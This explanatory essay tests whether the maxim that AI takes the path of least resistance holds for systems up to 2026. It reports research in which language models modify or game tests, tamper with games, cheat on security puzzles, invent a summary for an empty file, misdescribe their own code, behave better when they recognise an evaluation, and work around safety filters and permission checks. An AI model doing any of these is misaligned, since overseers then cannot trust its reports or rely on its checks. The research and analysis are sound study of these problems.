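Krakovna and colleagues compare an AI system that takes the path of least resistance to a student who copies someone else's homework. The teacher wants the student to learn but marks only the answers, so copied answers earn the same marks. The comparison helps anyone who has been to school see why a good score may be misleading, and why it's worth checking how a system got it.

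Unlike a student who copies, the evolved towers didn't know what their designers wanted and had no wish to avoid the work. They weren't avoiding walking, because no candidate had yet learned to walk.

Laziness also suggests saving effort, but many of these solutions are strenuous. Shane told her Dallas audience that simulated robots often somersault towards their goal because nobody has specified that they must conserve energy. In the maxim, "resistance" means the difficulty of finding a solution in training, which has little to do with the effort of carrying it out.

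Comparing AI to a lazy student also suggests the wrong remedy. A teacher might tell the student to try harder, but more training on Karl Sims's original score would have produced taller towers. Sims got rid of the towers by changing the scoring.

The book-club guide has a better analogy. Trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought from the tank, and some dolphins learned to tear large pieces into small ones and trade them in separately. The rule of one fish per piece fully explains this extra work. The analogy is still imperfect because a simulated tower, unlike a dolphin, has no desires. Shane's comparison with microbes avoids that problem. She told New Atlas that simulated organisms are "less human and more microbial", because they draw energy from errors in a simulation much as microbes draw it from rocks, heat or sunlight.

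She was inconsistent about this. She also wrote of "evil hacks" and "very literal-minded toddlers", and "sneaky" in her later term suggests intent, although she said in the same Dallas talk that algorithms "don't have agency". The reviewers exaggerated a habit already in her writing.

Language models have made "lazy" an even worse description. Bryan Cantrill, a programmer quoted by Willison (2026), complains that they lack "the virtue of laziness". People with little time look for a simple design, but "Work costs nothing to an LLM", so the model keeps adding code. This is compatible with the maxim, because training may have made long, clumsy programs easy to produce.

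The question of motive is less settled for these models than for Shane's towers. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems usually found their hacks by accident, while recent ones often reason about how they are being evaluated and then deliberately act to get a high reward. If so, "cheating" may be a fair description, but "laziness" would still be wrong, since these hacks are often sophisticated and take several steps.

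## Whether the maxim holds for later AI systems, 2020–2026

Whether the maxim holds for newer systems depends on what "least resistance" means. In 2020, when image classifiers were the usual test case, Geirhos and colleagues tried to make this precise by sorting the rules a network might learn into four nested groups. The first and largest contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The second contains the rules that get the training examples right, some only by memorising them. The third contains the rules that also work on new examples of the same kind. The fourth contains the intended rule, which also works on out-of-distribution tests. Shortcuts work on new examples of the same kind, so they can pass an ordinary test just as the intended rule does.

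"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the stars were larger) or by position. It learned position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

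Their network was fully connected, so each pixel had its own adjustable weights. An example with invented numbers shows why such a network can easily use position. Suppose a star covers 120 white pixels and a moon covers 80. If pixels in the stars' corners have a weight of +1 and pixels in the moons' corners have a weight of −1, a star adds up to +120 and a moon to −80, a gap of 200. If every pixel has a weight of +1, the sum is the number of white pixels and the gap is 40. Training in small steps tends to pick up the larger difference first. Shape is harder to learn than position or the number of white pixels, because the network has to compare neighbouring pixels wherever the object is.

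Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not take the shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the picture and so cannot weight the corners differently. They say that the network's architecture, training data, objective and training method together determine which solutions are easy. The usual objective for classifiers, for example, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple cue that works. Large training steps favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small steps make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise. They think the interactions between these factors are so poorly understood that strong claims are possible only for simple cases. That makes it hard to test their conclusion that networks "always" learn the easiest solution.

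### Is the maxim circular?

If people call a solution easy only because a system found it, the maxim can never be wrong. A falling tower would count as the path of least resistance, and so would a walking robot if one had evolved instead. The maxim is predictive only if someone can establish which solution is easier before the system finds one.

In a short research project, Gerson and Aditya set in advance how many points language models would give up by taking an honest route to winning a game. The models played a version of tic-tac-toe, with four in a row on a six-by-six board, against a program that played perfectly. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or loss deducted 1. The models could spend points on hints that gave the best move, or they could tamper with the game. They first lost a practice game, which gave them evidence that the opponent was strong. An honest win with one 2-point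 hint would be worth 8 points, but with one 11-point hint it would be worth −1, the same as losing.

Each model had 20 trials at each hint price. As the price rose, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro bought fewer hints and tampered more, in a roughly linear trend. At 11 points per hint, they almost never bought one. The same pattern appeared in chess. Three weaker models did not show it, and often bought hints even when an honest win was worth no more than a loss.

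This partly answers the objection, because the researchers had set the point penalty themselves and it predicted which way behaviour would shift. But the samples were small, and Gerson and Aditya call their findings preliminary. "Resistance" here means a penalty stated in the instructions to an already trained model, whereas for the falling towers it meant the difficulty of finding a solution during training.

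The models were also more likely to tamper after they had tried and failed, but merely telling them that the task was hard did not always have that effect. Trying to read the opponent's code made o3 more likely to tamper, even though the attempt failed and gave it no useful information. Gerson and Aditya could not explain why.

### Ability and shortcuts

Shane's first principle, that AI is dangerous because it's not smart enough, suggests that shortcuts should become rarer as systems improve. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested something close to this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine deliberately faulty objectives for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes care and an Atari game. They then trained networks of different sizes on each objective and scored them by a second measure representing what people actually wanted.

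In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled cars joining a highway. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the objective rewarded average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp. Stopping a car there can raise the average speed, even though the car never reaches its destination if it stays parked. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and must slow to 25 to let an eleventh in. The average speed is 25 if the eleventh car merges at that speed and about 27.3 if it stays on the ramp.

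Training on the faulty objective harmed the true goal in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size, so the change was hard to predict from smaller networks. One of the five, the epidemic simulation, depends on a debatable choice of true measure. The larger network imposed restrictions early and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but this counted as a failure because the true measure included the political damage from acting before people could see a crisis. Greater ability harmed the true goal only where the objective conflicted with it. In the Atari game, where the objective was to survive for as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points.

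Coding agents showed a similar tendency. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A test might, for instance, require a program to report that 7 is not prime. No program can both follow the instructions and pass, so every pass is a case of reward hacking. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered tasks from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming problems. More capable models generally cheated more. Exceptions included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, which cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

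These figures do not measure how often the models cheat when an honest solution exists, but they do show what happens when researchers make particular routes harder or easier. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero. Making them read-only stopped the models from editing them, but other tricks still worked. On another set of software tasks, an option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues also mention a case where the task was not designed to be impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that o3 had interfered with a task's timing to fool the scoring program.

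*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers tasks beyond coding. In one of its eight settings, a model acting as a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service model could send its rating link to friendly customers and withhold it from angry ones. Every model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 had the lowest.

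They also compared four pairs of models, each made up of a model and a version of it given reasoning training. This is reinforcement learning in which a model works through a problem at length and earns a reward for a correct result. In all four pairs, the trained version gamed the specification more often, by 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and roughly quadrupled in the coding ones.

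Some of that increase may reflect greater competence, because the untrained models struggled with the more complicated tasks and never got far enough to exploit them. Giving a finished model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed tasks more often at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but the error bars overlapped for three, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming.

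The effects of training on flawed rewards can also spread. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite 2025 research, including a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, that linked such training to models later sabotaging code and oversight. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models learned to exploit all four flawed set-ups they trained in, without being told to cheat.

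### Shortcuts that the instructions forbid

Shane's third principle, that an AI does not really understand the problem, was plainly true of the falling towers. But designers can tell a language model in writing what they want. Zhong and colleagues told their models to follow the written specification and never to modify the tests. On one set of tasks, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder still cheated, mainly by modifying the tests.

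Firmer instructions reduce cheating considerably. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under loosely worded instructions. Under instructions to stop and explain any faulty test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The same approach had less effect on larger software projects, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a similar limit on security puzzles, which ask a model to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. He gave 22 models 23 tasks each under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 attempts checked. With no warning, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating, often by searching the internet for a published solution. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of failure cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed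 some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under one of the warnings than without it. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure, as the maxim would predict when one easy route becomes less attractive and another stays open.

The prompt included the prohibition, so a lack of information about what people wanted cannot explain these results. It is less clear how the models interpreted the prohibition. Geirhos and colleagues warn against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its behaviour, and a model that breaks a rule may have given it little weight.

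Better evidence comes from models that describe the loophole. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models with reasoning training more often wrote that they could score well without doing the task. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article whose file was empty. It read the scoring code, saw that only the format counted and invented a summary instead of reporting that the file was empty.

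### Lower rates in late 2026

On several tests, the newest models take forbidden or unintended shortcuts less often than earlier ones. Some of the figures come from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. *Reward hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's April 2026 card, gives results for coding problems that have no honest solution. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, provides an independent comparison using tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating. The tests differ, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

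| Test | Earlier or rival model | Newer model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% | *Reward hacking* |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% | *Reward hacking* |
| Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% | OpenAI |
| A range of tempting tasks | Claude Opus 5.5: about 30% | Claude Fable 5.2: about 10% | peralice |
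| One tempting task | Claude Fable 5.1: 57% | Claude Fable 5.2: 34% | peralice |

OpenAI's result of zero may not hold in other settings. GPT-5.6 Sol took the test without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability elsewhere.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. When peralice added a line to the one tempting task identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions, giving figures that differed materially from those in its own code. It still exploited a weak scoring system on an ordinary programming task. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

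Anthropic's own audits offer similar evidence. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not say whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Charles Ofria had a similar difficulty with programs that evolved to behave differently in his test environment.

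Evidence from actual use avoids part of this problem. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that monitoring inside the company caught the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or starting helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. These workarounds were aimed at finishing the user's task. The rate covers far more than tasks with a tempting loophole, so it cannot be compared with the percentages in the table.

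The lower rates do not show that shortcuts come from too little intelligence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that developers patch training tasks when they find models exploiting them, and such patches could lower the rates without any gain in ability. Models of similar ability also differed widely in the 2025 tests. Ability seems to affect which shortcuts a model can find, while training and instructions affect how often it uses them.

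### The cake and the hallway

In her April 2018 post on AI Weirdness, Shane argued that AI's tendency to take the easier route is reassuring. Killing all humans is "really really hard", she wrote, so if baking a delicious cake also solves the problem, machine learning will go with the cake. In her book she imagines a darker case, in which an AI that has to keep people out of a dangerous hallway does so by killing them.

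The same principle produces both outcomes. The system uses the cake only if it scores as well as killing and is easier for that system. In the hallway example, suppose the objective subtracts a point for each person who enters and counts nothing else. If 100 people come by and five ignore a warning sign, the sign scores −5. A locked door scores 0, and so does killing everyone who approaches, so the objective ranks killing above the sign and level with the door.

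The outcome depends on what the system can do. A system that controls only the lock will lock the door, but an armed robot with no access to the lock can score 0 only by killing. Subtracting 1,000 points for each person harmed would make the sign a better option for the robot than killing, if the system detects harm reliably and cannot interfere with the count.

Shane's reassurance also depends on killing being hard, but how hard a task is depends on the system's ability, as Pan and colleagues' larger traffic networks showed on a much smaller scale. The other half of her argument is that a harmless solution scores just as well, but in the impossible coding tasks no harmless solution scored as well as cheating. The cake and hallway examples are useful for working out what an objective permits, but they are not evidence of how likely a lethal shortcut is.

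### Shane on chatbots

Shane has applied similar reasoning to chatbots without using the maxim. In an interview that Scientific American reprinted in 2025, she said that chatbots are trained "to sound correct and be probable" and that nothing fundamentally ties them to real-world accuracy. She saw a mismatch between that goal and people's use of chatbots to look things up. In the maxim's terms, a plausible answer is the path of least resistance because it satisfies the training objective and is often easier to produce than a true one.

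Shane's example was a giraffe born without spots at a Tennessee zoo in 2023. The internet had hardly any pictures of such an animal, and image-labelling systems described this one as spotted. It was an out-of-distribution test, much like her pictures of sheep in odd places five years earlier.

Shane concluded that generative AI is not a good choice when a correct answer is important. She saw more value in voicemail transcription, where a few errors do little harm, and in drug discovery, where researchers test the suggestions in a laboratory. She admitted that she had not predicted how willing people would be to sell unreliable AI text, including mushroom-hunting guides with dangerous advice.

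Shane's maxim is too broad for the models of 2026. The reasoning models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied had trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, so correctness was part of their objective. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 advanced the state of the art in coding and improved at new mathematical and scientific problems. The maxim holds up better for facts that a model recalls without looking them up. Mythos 5.1 answered such questions more often than Mythos 5 did, and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones.
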